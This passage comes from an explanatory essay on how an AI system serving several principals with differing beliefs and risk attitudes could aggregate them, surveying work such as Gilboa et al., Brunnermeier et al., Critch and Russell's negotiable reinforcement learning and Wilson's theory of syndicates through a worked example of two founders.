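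Ana's expertise should matter in other decisions. Suppose the company can either build a product that brings each founder 10 units if the industry adopts E and nothing otherwise, or take a sure 6 units each. If the assistant weights the founders' beliefs equally, the product is worth 5 to each, so it declines. If it gives Ana's beliefs more weight, so that the averaged probability of E is 0.74, the product is worth 7.4 to each, and it chooses to build. Ben, who values the product at 2, will object, but the assistant is using Ana's knowledge for his benefit as much as for hers. Dietrich's rules allow this because they give each member one weight for beliefs and another for values. Mongin and Pivato's ex ante compromise does not, because a founder who gave the actual outcome a higher probability counts for more once it happens.

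The assistant then has to decide who the better forecaster is. In *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism*, Billot and Qu (2022) let the members decide by how much they trust each other. Suppose Ana gives half the weight to Ben's opinion and half to her own, while Ben gives a quarter to Ana's and three-quarters to his own. After one round of averaging, Ana is at 0.5 and Ben at 0.35. After another they are at about 0.43 and 0.39, and if they continue they settle on 0.4, the same result as a single average with one-third of the weight on Ana's original opinion and two-thirds on Ben's. If they average geometrically instead, they settle on about 0.39. But Ben has more influence because he gives Ana's opinion less weight than she gives his, which doesn't necessarily mean he is better informed.

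Belief weights based on a track record are harder to dispute. After the year without adoption, correct updating raised Ben's belief weight to 0.6 because he had given that outcome a higher probability. An assistant could keep adjusting belief weights this way after every forecast without changing the weights on well-being.

If forecasts influence decisions, though, the founders have a reason to exaggerate them. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) examines this problem for people whose disagreement does not come from different information. Ben thinks the company should treat adoption as 20% likely, but an equally weighted linear average of the founders' forecasts gives 50%. If he reports 0%, the average falls to 40%. Under geometric pooling, the same lie acts as a veto and lowers the result to 0%. If Ana retaliates by reporting 100%, the linear average returns to 50%, but the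 geometric rule breaks down because every state has a pooled value of 0.

The assistant could also rely on its own forecast or on one from outside the company. Mongin and Pivato's ex post compromise permits this, and it would remove the founders' reason to exaggerate. Ana's and Ben's interests would still have equal weight. But an assistant that set aside both founders' beliefs would owe them some evidence that its forecasts were better than theirs.

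## What if the assistant keeps several beliefs instead of one?

Any average of Ana's and Ben's beliefs commits the assistant to one probability of adoption, although nobody knows which probability is right. The assistant could instead use the whole range from Ben's 0.2 to Ana's 0.8. In some choices, the same option is best at every probability in that range. In others, the best option depends on the probability, so the assistant has no ranking of the options and needs a further rule for choosing.

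### Could one belief justify the agreement?

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose that a unanimous preference should count only if some single belief, which nobody has to hold, could justify it for everyone it affects. Ana wants to wait only if the probability is above 0.6, and Ben only if it is below 0.4, so no single belief justifies their agreement and it doesn't count.

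Deals that share out a risk usually pass this test. Agnes has an idea for a start-up that will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million invested if it fails. She gives it a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, gives it only 30%, but he puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. They disagree as widely as Ana and Ben do, but both would want the deal at any probability of success above one in six, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

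The assistant can apply the test from the payoff table alone, without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a justifying belief exists exactly when, however we weight the people involved, the option gives a higher weighted total than the alternative in at least one state. With equal weights, waiting gives a lower total than splitting in both states, so the agreement fails the test. The weights don't have to be fair, because any weights that give waiting a lower total in both states rule out the agreement. The assistant never asks for forecasts, so the founders gain nothing by exaggerating them, though they could still misstate their payoffs.

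An agreement that fails the test also exposes the founders to exploitation. Anyone who hears that they both want to wait can infer that Ana thinks adoption likely and Ben thinks it unlikely. A bookmaker could then offer them a bet against each other at even odds and charge both a fee. Gilboa and colleagues prove that such a bet is available if and only if the agreement fails the test, provided people care only about their own wealth and do not seek risk.

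Splitting can't pass the test either, because neither founder prefers it, so the assistant still has no ranking of the two.

### Which beliefs may serve as a justification?

Gilboa and colleagues accept any belief as a justification, even one outside the range of the members' own beliefs. If two people disagree about a probability, at least one of them is wrong, and both may be.

This makes the test easy to manipulate. Suppose someone adds a third state to the founders' table, in which a buyer pays each founder 100 units, but only if the company has waited. Both founders consider this state impossible. But if it had a probability of 0.1 and the two original states 0.45 each, waiting would be worth 14.5 units to each founder, so their agreement would now count. Gilboa and colleagues recognise the problem and advise care in defining the states.

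Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, closes the loophole by requiring the justifying belief to match every probability on which the members agree. Ana and Ben both give the buyer a probability of 0, so the assistant must too, and waiting fails again. But the assistant now has to find out what the founders believe, and they may agree on a probability that is badly wrong, as they did in the urn case.

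### Is the option better under every reasonable belief?

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, disregard the agreement and compare the results directly. They begin with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow had a natural or an artificial filling. Each was 90% sure he was right. The loser would pay the winner $100, but settling the bet required cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to replace it for $50. Each expected to gain $35, but together they would lose $50 whoever won.

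Under the belief-neutral criterion, one option is better than another if its expected total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. The reasonable beliefs are normally the members' own and all mixtures of them, which for the founders means every probability from 0.2 to 0.8. At every probability in that range, waiting has an expected total of 10 and splitting has 12, so the assistant should split.

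Ana and Ben can each check this using their own probability. Each will calculate that they gain 2 units by waiting and the other loses 4. Brunnermeier and colleagues call this an externality, the economists' term for a loss that one person's choice imposes on another, although one of the three disagreed with stretching the word that far. They intend the criterion for cases with good evidence that some beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. If Ana and Ben had simply started from different probabilities, Duffie's argument for leaving them alone would be harder to dismiss.

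The totals still depend on how the assistant weights the founders. With a weight of 0.7 on Ana, waiting has the higher total at her probability and splitting has the higher total at Ben's, so neither option is better under every belief. Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore offer a second version that doesn't use weights. In this version, an option is inefficient if, under each reasonable belief, some available alternative is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. The alternative can differ between beliefs.

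Suppose the company can give Ana and Ben unequal shares of the 12 units from splitting. At a probability of 0.8, waiting is worth 8 to Ana and 2 to Ben, so giving Ana 9 and Ben 3 is better for both. At 0.5, giving each of them 6 is better for both. A suitable division exists at every probability, so the assistant can rule out waiting without choosing any weights. If only the equal split is available, the argument fails, because Ana does better by waiting at 0.8.

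The belief-neutral criterion can leave options unranked even when a shared belief would justify the founders' agreement. Suppose waiting also brings Ben 5 units if the industry adopts E. Both founders still want to wait. At a shared probability of 0.7, waiting would be worth 7 to Ana and 6.5 to Ben, so their agreement passes the no-betting test. But the expected total from waiting is now 14 at Ana's probability and 11 at Ben's, while splitting gives 12. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening in such cases, so the founders could wait. Qu worries that allowing only trades that pass under every belief would block far more of them and might depress economic activity.

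### Principals who are unsure of the odds

So far each founder has had one precise probability, but many people would find a range of probabilities plausible. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) give every member such a range, and give the group one too. A person clearly prefers one option to another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in their range. If which option has the higher expected utility depends on the probability, the person reserves judgement.

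The natural version of the Pareto principle is that the group should share any clear preference that all its members have. Danan and colleagues assume, as Zuber did, that each member has some pair of outcomes that only they care about. They prove that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and that the group may use only probabilities that every member with a positive weight finds plausible.

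The reason is again bets that affect only one founder. Suppose Ana finds probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8 plausible, and Ben from 0.2 to 0.6. A bet that pays only Ana, 10 units if the industry adopts E, is worth at least 4 to her at every probability in her range, and Ben is indifferent, so the assistant can't use a probability below 0.4 for the group. The same bet paying only Ben is worth at most 6 to him, so the assistant can't use one above 0.6 either. Waiting may now be worth anything from 4 to 8 to each founder. Neither clearly prefers it to a sure 6, so they don't conflict over it.

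Under the founders' original beliefs, no probability is plausible to both, so the assistant must give one founder a weight of zero. Letting the assistant reserve judgement doesn't help, because Danan and colleagues prove that if all the members have precise beliefs, the group must too, and Mongin's dictatorship result then applies again.

A principal can also gain power by stating a precise belief. If Ana insisted on exactly 0.5 while Ben kept his range of 0.2 to 0.6, the assistant would have to use 0.5 as long as both had positive weight. A founder could impose a belief on the company by pretending to be certain of it.

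Danan and colleagues weaken the principle to include members whose beliefs have nothing in common. The group now has to adopt the members' shared clear preference only when they all value the possible outcomes in the same way. It may then use any probabilities that are mixtures of the members' beliefs. In one of their examples, the French government puts the chance of severe global warming under some policy at 10% to 30%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. The European Commission may then use any figures between 10% and 60%.

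For the original founders, the assistant may use any beliefs from 0.2 to 0.8. It can keep the whole range, as in the belief-neutral criterion, or use a single average. It may also adopt Ana's 0.8 and ignore Ben's belief, so the principle doesn't give a designer much guidance.

### Should the assistant respect indecision?

Kurata and Nakamura (2025) argue in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that a member's indecision is also informative. Under the usual Pareto principle, one undecided member is enough to prevent unanimity. They add a counterpart principle that if no member considers one option at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either. This covers members who prefer the other option and members who can't decide.

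The new principle causes trouble even when the founders agree completely about the odds. Suppose both find every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. Neither can judge splitting at least as good as waiting, because waiting is worth 8 to Ana at 0.8 and 8 to Ben at 0.2. The assistant therefore may not judge splitting at least as good either, even though splitting gives a higher total in both states. This is spurious unanimity again, because the founders' doubts rest on opposite ends of the range.

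Kurata and Nakamura prove that the problem is general if each member has some pair of outcomes that only they care about. The group can then give weight to several members only if they all hold the same precise probability, and otherwise it must take its values from one person. This is more restrictive than the result under the usual Pareto principle, which lets a group give weight to everyone as long as their ranges of probabilities overlap.

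They again apply the principle only when everyone values the outcomes in the same way. No matter which probability we pick from each member's range, the group's range must include some mixture of the ones we picked.

Suppose Ana finds probabilities of 0.6 to 0.8 plausible for the industry adopting E, and Ben finds 0.2 to 0.3 plausible. A joint project would bring each of them 10 units if the industry adopts E and nothing otherwise. The alternative is a sure 7 units each. Ana is undecided and Ben is against the project, so neither founder considers it at least as good as the sure payment. Danan and colleagues' weaker principle would still let the assistant adopt 0.8 as its only probability and choose the project. Kurata and Nakamura's principle forbids this, because if we pick 0.6 from Ana's range and 0.3 from Ben's, the assistant's range must include a probability between them.

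If the founders have the same range, an assistant that follows both of these restricted principles must keep exactly that range, so it can't be more certain than they are. Oddly, it can replace the founders' ranges with a single probability when the ranges are separate, but not when they share more than one value. With ranges of 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.3, the assistant can use 0.5 alone. With ranges of 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6, it can't use a single probability, because both founders find 0.4 and 0.6 plausible and the assistant must keep both values.

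### Acting without a ranking

Suppose the company can choose either the joint project or a sure 6 units for each founder. Across the founders' original range of probabilities, from 0.2 to 0.8, the project's expected total runs from 4 to 16, while the sure option gives 12. The assistant therefore can't rank the two options, even though the company must choose one.

The assistant could keep the status quo until some alternative is better under every belief, as in the economist Truman Bewley's theory of individual choice. A company that had already started the project would then continue it, and one that already had the sure income would keep it, even if the founders' beliefs and interests were the same in both companies. Whoever chooses the default therefore largely determines the result. The default may also be unclear. For example, "Wait and commit" commits the whole budget to one founder's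 line, although it sounds like doing nothing.

Choosing freely between unranked options is risky too. The assistant could exchange the sure 6 each for the project, and later exchange the project for a sure 5.5 each. Neither exchange is worse under every belief, but together they leave each founder half a unit worse off for certain. An assistant that stuck to the status quo would avoid this loss.

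The assistant could also judge each option by its worst case, the lowest expected total in the range. The project then scores 4 and loses to the sure option. Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, analyse a group that decides this way although each member has a single precise belief, so that its uncertainty comes entirely from their disagreement. Danan and colleagues consider a more general formula:

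score = α × lowest expected utility + (1 − α) × highest expected utility

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the group's caution, and it may differ from option to option. They prove that almost any consistent way of filling the gaps in the group's ranking fits this formula. The project scores 16 − 12α, so if α is the same for every option, the assistant chooses the project only when α is below one third.

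When the assistant keeps the whole range of beliefs, the person with the most extreme belief gains influence. Suppose the alternative to the project is only a sure 1 unit for each founder. At any probability between 0.2 and 0.8, the project is worth at least 2 to each founder, so it is better under every belief in the range. Then a third founder, Dana, joins with the same stake in the project and a probability of 0.05, at which the project is worth only 0.5 to each of them. The assistant can no longer rank the two options, and if it goes by the worst case, it rejects the project. If it instead averaged the three beliefs equally, the probability would be 0.35 and the project would be worth 3.5 to each founder.

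Dana could get the same veto by pretending to be pessimistic. Brunnermeier and colleagues let a planner exclude beliefs it knows are wrong, but to do this the assistant has to judge its principals' forecasts, which it could avoid by keeping every belief.

Often the best response is to ask. The project beats a sure 6 each only if the probability of adoption is above 0.6, so the founders only have to agree on whether it is. The assistant can tell them this and ask for evidence. It can also drop any option that another one beats throughout the range, to leave them fewer to discuss. But asking is slow, and an assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions can't consult its principals about each one. Asking may also leave Ana's and Ben's beliefs unchanged, in which case Ana will still want the project and Ben the sure income.

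### A planner that distrusts every belief

Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, considers a planner who fears that all the members' beliefs may be wrong. The planner imagines every possible belief p, including those outside the range, and scores an option by

the lowest value, over all p, of: expected utility under p + λ × distance from p to the nearest plausible belief

The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A small λ means strong distrust, because the planner then takes even distant beliefs seriously. Suppose λ is 10 and utility is the founders' total well-being. If only Ana's probability of 0.8 is plausible, the joint project scores about 11.8, down from an expected total of 16. If only Ben's probability of 0.2 is plausible, it scores about 1.9, down from 4.

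Mudekereza proves that if this planner may select its plausible beliefs from the members' beliefs and their mixtures, it will end up with one member's belief. The result depends on the planner selecting the beliefs that give its best option the highest score. A smaller set of beliefs helps because it contains fewer bad cases. If offered a choice between the project and a sure 5 for each member, the planner would adopt Ana's belief, because the project then scores 11.8, while the best available score under Ben's belief is 10. This is wishful thinking, which is strange for a cautious planner. A designer can prevent it by fixing the range of plausible beliefs in advance.

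Mudekereza shows that even then the mixtures make no difference, because an option's lowest score always comes from one of the members' own beliefs. That belief is Ben's for the joint project, but it would be Ana's for a project that pays only if the industry rejects E. So neither founder is a dictator, and the result seems less damaging than Mudekereza's term "impossibility" suggests.

Mudekereza recovers an average by returning to Danan and colleagues' stronger principle, under which the group uses only beliefs that its members share. If Ana has a range of beliefs around 0.8 and Ben has an equally wide range around 0.2, and the two ranges just touch, the assistant must use the point where they meet, 0.5. This works only for ranges of exactly that width. Narrower ranges would have no beliefs in common.

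### Unknown odds and attitudes to risk

The parameter α measures caution about unknown odds. For a fair coin toss, the lowest and highest expected utilities are the same, so α has no effect, but a founder's attitude to risk still matters.

The two kinds of caution can produce the same choice. Suppose Ben prefers a sure 3 units to a bet that pays him 10 if the industry adopts E. He may be confident that the probability is 0.5 and use r(p) = p², which makes the bet worth 2.5. Or he may be risk-neutral, consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible and go by the worst case, which makes the bet worth 2. To find out which explanation is right, the assistant can offer him the same prize on a coin toss. If he is risk-averse, he will still take the sure 3, but if he is only unsure of the probability, he will value the toss at 5 and accept it. A reliable forecast of 0.5 for the original bet would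 also lead him to accept that bet if he were unsure of the probability, but not if he were risk-averse.

Danan and colleagues' limits on the group's beliefs apply however cautious the members are about unknown odds. A designer therefore can't work out what α should be from those limits, or from the founders' attitudes to known risks. Ana and Ben could both be happy to gamble on coin tosses and still want their assistant to be careful with doubtful forecasts.

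Principals may also know the odds but be unsure how much risk they want to take. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent such a person by several utility functions, which here describe only choices under risk. Under their principle about indecision, whichever utility function we pick for each member, the group must keep some weighted sum of the ones we picked among its own utility functions.

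In the earlier bonus example, suppose Ana is risk-neutral and Ben can't tell whether he is risk-neutral too or has the square-root utility. With equal weights, the assistant would give up an even chance of $0 or $100 for a sure payment of at least $50 if Ben is risk-neutral, and at least about $38.20 if he has the square-root utility. If the company offers a sure $45, the assistant can't rank it against the gamble. Better forecasts won't help, because everyone already knows the odds, so the assistant has to learn more about Ben.

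## Should the assistant settle disagreements as bets?

The assistant could also leave Ana's and Ben's beliefs as they are and favour whichever of them turns out to predict events better. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, studied principals who disagree about the odds and share a machine that acts for them over time. The principals choose a policy, a complete plan for what the machine will do after anything it might observe. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, when each judges by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal policy must shift priority towards whichever principal predicts the observations better, as if the principals had bet on them.

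### Betting on a cake

In one example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets half, which they value at 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

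A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights can't carry it out, because no fixed weights let both of them expect 27. Suppose Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and halving it scores 20, whatever the colour. The robot therefore gives the whole cake to Alice if r is above two-thirds, gives it to Bob if r is below one-third, and halves it in between. At exactly one-third, the robot could use the colour to choose between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, but Alice would still never get more than half.

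### How the weights change

Let w₁ and w₂ be the principals' starting weights. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that their original beliefs gave to everything the assistant has since observed, taking its own actions as given. At each step, a Pareto-optimal assistant chooses the action with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

where E₁[U₁] is the first principal's expected utility from that action, calculated from that principal's own updated beliefs, and E₂[U₂] is the same for the second. The utilities only have to represent what each principal wants to maximise on average, though in the founders' case they also measure well-being.

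If the principals share all their beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and drop out of the comparison. The weights then never change, and the rule is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the two principals' expected utilities. The assistant can pick a policy at random at the start, so it can also reach any point on the straight line between two policies. The points therefore form a convex set, and each point on its outer edge maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of weights. A Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises such a sum.

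Suppose a decision problem begins with a hidden toss of a weighted coin. With probability w₁, the world works as the first principal believes and the goal is to maximize that principal's utility. With probability w₂, the second principal's beliefs and utility apply instead. A policy's expected score in this problem is the same weighted sum, so the assistant should act as if it faced this problem without knowing how the coin landed. After the assistant makes observations, each principal's new weight is the probability that the coin landed on their side. By Bayes' rule, these weights are proportional to w₁ × P₁(observations) and w₂ × P₂(observations).

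The coin links being right about the world to having goals that deserve priority, which are normally separate. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) calls the coin a fiction and notes that many people would consider the link a category mistake. But the principals don't have to believe in the link, because the result follows from Pareto optimality alone.

### Ana and Ben over several decisions

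Suppose the company waits, the industry adopts E, and the assistant can still choose between spending everything on Ana's line and a split worth 6 units to each founder. Ana gave adoption a probability of 0.8 and Ben gave it 0.2, so their equal starting weights become 4:1 in Ana's favor. Ana's line scores 4 × 10 = 40 and the split scores 4 × 6 + 6 = 30, so Ana gets everything. If the industry rejects E, Ben gets everything.

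This is the ex ante compromise that Mongin and Pivato described, extended to a series of decisions. Mongin's impossibility theorem does not apply because the assistant has no single belief of its own.

The new weights also apply to everything the assistant does afterwards. Suppose the industry next considers a second standard. The founders again give adoption probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and both think the two decisions are independent. If the industry adopts this standard too, the weights become 16:1. The assistant will then let Ben lose almost 16 units so that Ana gains one. If the industry rejects the second standard, the weights return to 1:1.

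Milder disagreements also add up. Suppose Alice and Bob are each only 60% sure about the colour. A red cake changes the weights only to 3:2, so the robot still cuts it in half. If they also disagree by 60% to 40% about the flavour, and Alice is right about both, the weights reach 9:4 and she gets the whole cake. Each of them expects 20.4 from this policy, slightly more than they would from always halving the cake.

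If the assistant weighted each principal's beliefs by their track record, good forecasts would change only how much it trusts that principal's forecasts. Under Critch and Russell's rule, good forecasts also make the principal's well-being count for more.

### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the rule. The agent moves across a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the agent slips on 20% of its moves.

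In the first run, the agent never slipped. It started towards goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The first principal had considered slipping impossible, while the second had given each move only a 0.8 probability of success. Each success therefore multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1.25, and eight of them raised it about sixfold. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal's weight fell to zero and would have stayed there whatever the agent saw later.

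The experiment confirms that the rule works as the theorem predicts, but both principals supplied complete models of the lake in advance. One reviewer of the paper pointed out that the agent planned from these models and did not learn from rewards, despite the name "reinforcement learning".

### What the principals have to know and report

Critch and Russell assume that the principals' beliefs are common knowledge and that neither wants to revise them further. By Aumann's theorem, people who started with the same probabilities could not still disagree at that point. The rule is therefore meant for disagreements that remain after discussion.

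If Ben has evidence that Ana hasn't seen, she would do better to learn it than to bet against it. Critch suggests that principals might trade information for influence, so that Ana gives up some of her starting weight if Ben tells her what he knows. He leaves the terms to future work.

The principals also have to report their beliefs honestly, and the rule does not ensure that Ana and Ben will. Another reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) thought that it would, because a principal who supplies an accurate model gains influence. But the assistant abandons the equal split only if one founder's weight is more than one and a half times the other's, and Ana can exploit this. Suppose Ben honestly reports 0.2, while Ana believes 0.8 but reports 0.4. If the industry adopts E, the weights become 0.4 to 0.2, and Ana still gets all 10 units. If it rejects E, they become 0.6 to 0.8,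 which is close enough for the assistant to split, so Ana gets 6 units instead of the nothing she would get if she had reported honestly. By her real belief she now expects 9.2 units, up from 8, while Ben expects only 4.8 by his.

Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes bets that avoid this problem when pooling language models' predictions. Each model reports a forecast and chooses a stake. Even if the models hold different beliefs, none can expect to gain by misreporting its own while the others keep to their strategies. A model's stake grows with the margin by which it expects to beat a benchmark set by the others, and is zero if it doesn't expect to beat it. These bets reward good forecasting, but the assistant also has to decide whose interests to serve.

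Even if the principals report honestly, they have to agree on starting weights. Pareto optimality does not determine these weights, because a policy that serves Ana and ignores Ben is also Pareto-optimal. Critch expects principals to bargain over the weights, and each will refuse any deal that looks worse than having their own assistant.

### When the payoff can be divided

So far, the founders could bet only through their choice of project. If they can also transfer units of well-being to each other, they have a better bet than waiting. The company can split the budget now, which produces 12 units in either state, and give all 12 to Ana if the industry adopts E and to Ben if it does not. Each founder then expects 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 units, compared with 8 from waiting. Because they can bet directly, they no longer have a reason to choose the project with the lower total.

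The economist Robert Wilson studied syndicates in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968). A syndicate is a group that has to make a joint decision under uncertainty and will share the payoff. Its members may differ in their beliefs, their tolerance for risk, or both. Wilson had already found a special case in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) in which a syndicate acts like one individual, whose belief and attitude to risk can be derived from those of the members with explicit formulas.

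The formulas are simplest for exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−x/t), which here represents only choices under risk. The number t is the person's risk tolerance, which does not depend on their wealth. Someone with a tolerance of $3 million would just about accept an even chance of winning $3 million or losing $1.5 million, according to a rule of thumb in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004).

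If all the members have exponential utility and share risks efficiently, the group's tolerance is the sum of theirs. Its probability for each state is proportional to

p₁^(t₁/T) × p₂^(t₂/T)

where T = t₁ + t₂ is the total tolerance. This is geometric pooling, with each member's belief weighted by their share of the group's tolerance.

Suppose Ana's tolerance is $3 million and Ben's is $1 million, and their probabilities of adoption are still 0.8 and 0.2. Ana's belief gets three-quarters of the weight. Her odds of adoption are 4 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 4, so the group's odds are 4^0.75 × 0.25^0.25 = 2, or 2 to 1, and its probability is 2/3. With equal tolerances, the group's probability would be 1/2.

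Ana's belief counts for more because she is bolder and so makes a larger bet at any given odds. At a probability of 1/2, she would want to bet three times as much on adoption as Ben would against it. The odds have to move against her, to a probability of 2/3, before she and Ben want to bet the same amount. At those odds, Ana wins about $0.69 million from Ben if the industry adopts E and pays him about $1.39 million if it does not. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (2013) derives the same formula for the price of a security that pays $1 if an event occurs, when all traders have constant risk aversion.

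These tolerances can determine which projects the company chooses. Suppose a project would earn it $2 million if the industry adopts E and lose $2 million otherwise. With a tolerance of $4 million and a probability of 2/3, the group values the project at about $0.19 million and accepts it. If Ana and Ben swap tolerances but keep their beliefs, the group's probability falls to 1/3. The group then values the project at about −$1.05 million and rejects it, even though nobody has learned anything new about the standard.

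*Who should we believe?* (Gollier, 2003) defends this kind of weighting on the grounds that a decision should take into account the expectations of the people who bear the risk. On this view, a fully insured member's belief should not affect the decision. This weighting is reasonable for a group of investors who have agreed how to share gains and losses. It is less reasonable for a company whose employees bear some of the risk without being party to the bet, or for a founder who is cautious because they have no savings.

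Smith shows why how a group shares its payoff matters even if everyone agrees on the odds. If Ana and Ben each own half the company, Ana wants it to act with a risk tolerance of $6 million, since she bears only half of any loss, and Ben wants $2 million. If Ana owns three-quarters, both want $4 million. An assistant that can adjust the founders' shares can therefore remove their disagreement about risk instead of choosing how much weight to give each founder.

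Other attitudes to risk lead to other ways of pooling beliefs. Gollier shows that if all the members have logarithmic utility, the group's belief is a linear average of theirs. If they are all risk-neutral, the whole payoff in each state goes to whoever has the highest weighted probability for that state. With many other utility functions, the group has no fixed belief, because the influence of each member's belief depends on how rich the group is. *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) gives an example in which two people with logarithmic utility act as one individual with the average of their beliefs. If one of them has square-root utility instead, they no longer act as one individual.

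Wilson concluded that a group with differing beliefs can act as one individual only if, in each state, every member's share rises linearly with the total payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) showed in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* that such shares are sufficient but not necessary.

Mongin's theorem does not rule out these results, because a syndicate uses its belief only to rank total payoffs. The members then divide each total according to their own beliefs. That works for money, but an assistant often decides about things its principals can't divide or trade, such as whose meeting to move.

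### Should the founders accept the bet?

Ana and Ben both want the bet, so each expects to do worse if the assistant refuses it. Critch and Russell think this affects whether people will share AI systems at all. Their examples are office assistants controlled by a team, household robots shared by a family, and security systems run jointly by several companies or countries. If a shared system looks worse to its users than separate ones, they will buy separate ones. Critch mainly worries that countries unable to agree on a joint policy for a powerful AI system will race to build their own, which would leave each with less time to make its system safe.

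The objection from spurious unanimity applies in full, as it did to the duel. Alice and Bob expect a combined 54 from their bet, but the actual total will be 30, and cutting the cake in half would have given them 40. Gilboa and colleagues contrast such bets with ordinary trade, using an example in which Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas. If Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple, both get what they wanted. When they bet on the colour of a cake, one of them will be disappointed, and no probability they shared could make the bet attractive to both.

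Bets on a fixed total are easier to defend. If the company splits the budget and the founders bet with the 12 units, the total stays at 12 whoever wins. A critic can still object that the result is unequal, but not that the founders wasted anything.

The weights can become extremely unequal, however. If Ana wins ten independent bets in a row at the original odds, the weights reach about a million to one and the assistant practically stops working for Ben. Luck can also produce large gaps. Suppose the founders disagree about a hundred unrelated events, each of which in fact has an even chance of happening. Ana gives each event a probability of 0.55 and Ben gives it 0.45, so neither is the better forecaster. But over a third of the time, one of them will win at least ten more bets than the other, which moves the weights to at least 7.4:1.

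A designer could limit how far the weights can move, but this would give up Pareto optimality. Another reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer deal to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The same reviewer doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work.

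### When the loser wants to renegotiate

After the industry adopts E, Ben will get nothing if the assistant keeps to the agreement and 6 units if it splits the budget, so he has good reason to ask for new terms. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach depends on the principals upholding the contract after its implicit bets are settled. They also leave for later the case in which principals keep some control over the system, which is normal for an assistant that takes instructions every day.

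Desai and colleagues examined how the frozen-lake agreement would look to the losing principal. From each position the agent reached, they ran 100 simulations based on that principal's beliefs to estimate their remaining expected reward. In the run without slips, the principal who wanted goal 2 stayed optimistic until the agent changed direction, when the estimate fell sharply. In the other run, the losing principal's expected reward collapsed after the first slip. Desai and colleagues warn that principals in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, but their agent had no way to prevent this.

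The assistant could offer smaller bets. Suppose it can unequally divide the 12 units that splitting produces, and either founder could leave at any time with resources worth 3 units. If it promises 9 units to the founder who predicts correctly and 3 to the other, the loser gains nothing by leaving. Each founder expects 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8 units, compared with 6 from an equal split. But if each could leave with 6, the assistant could not hold them to any bet, because the loser would leave.

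## Whose attitude to risk should the assistant use?

Even an assistant that serves one principal, and agrees with her about every probability, has to decide how much risk to run. Suppose Ana is ill and her assistant must choose between the two treatments in Thoma's example, a certain loss of 2 years of life or a 10% chance of losing 18. A risk-neutral assistant would choose the second, because its average loss is only 1.8 years. But if Ana is cautious, with r(p) = p², she gives the 90% chance of losing nothing a weight of only 0.81. She would then choose the first treatment, because the second is as bad for her as a certain loss of 0.19 × 18, or about 3.4 years.

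### Permissive, required or deferential?

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma distinguishes three answers. Under the permissive answer, the assistant may use any reasonable attitude to risk, such as the one its developers prefer. Under the required answer, everyone who chooses for others must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whatever Ana thinks of it. Under the deferential answer, the assistant must follow Ana's own attitude, as far as it knows what that is.

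Intuition doesn't settle whose attitude to risk the assistant should use, because philosophers' intuitions conflict. Buchak finds it intuitive that we have to defer to a person's attitude if we know it, but Luc Bovens finds it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, even if they are rational and fully informed.

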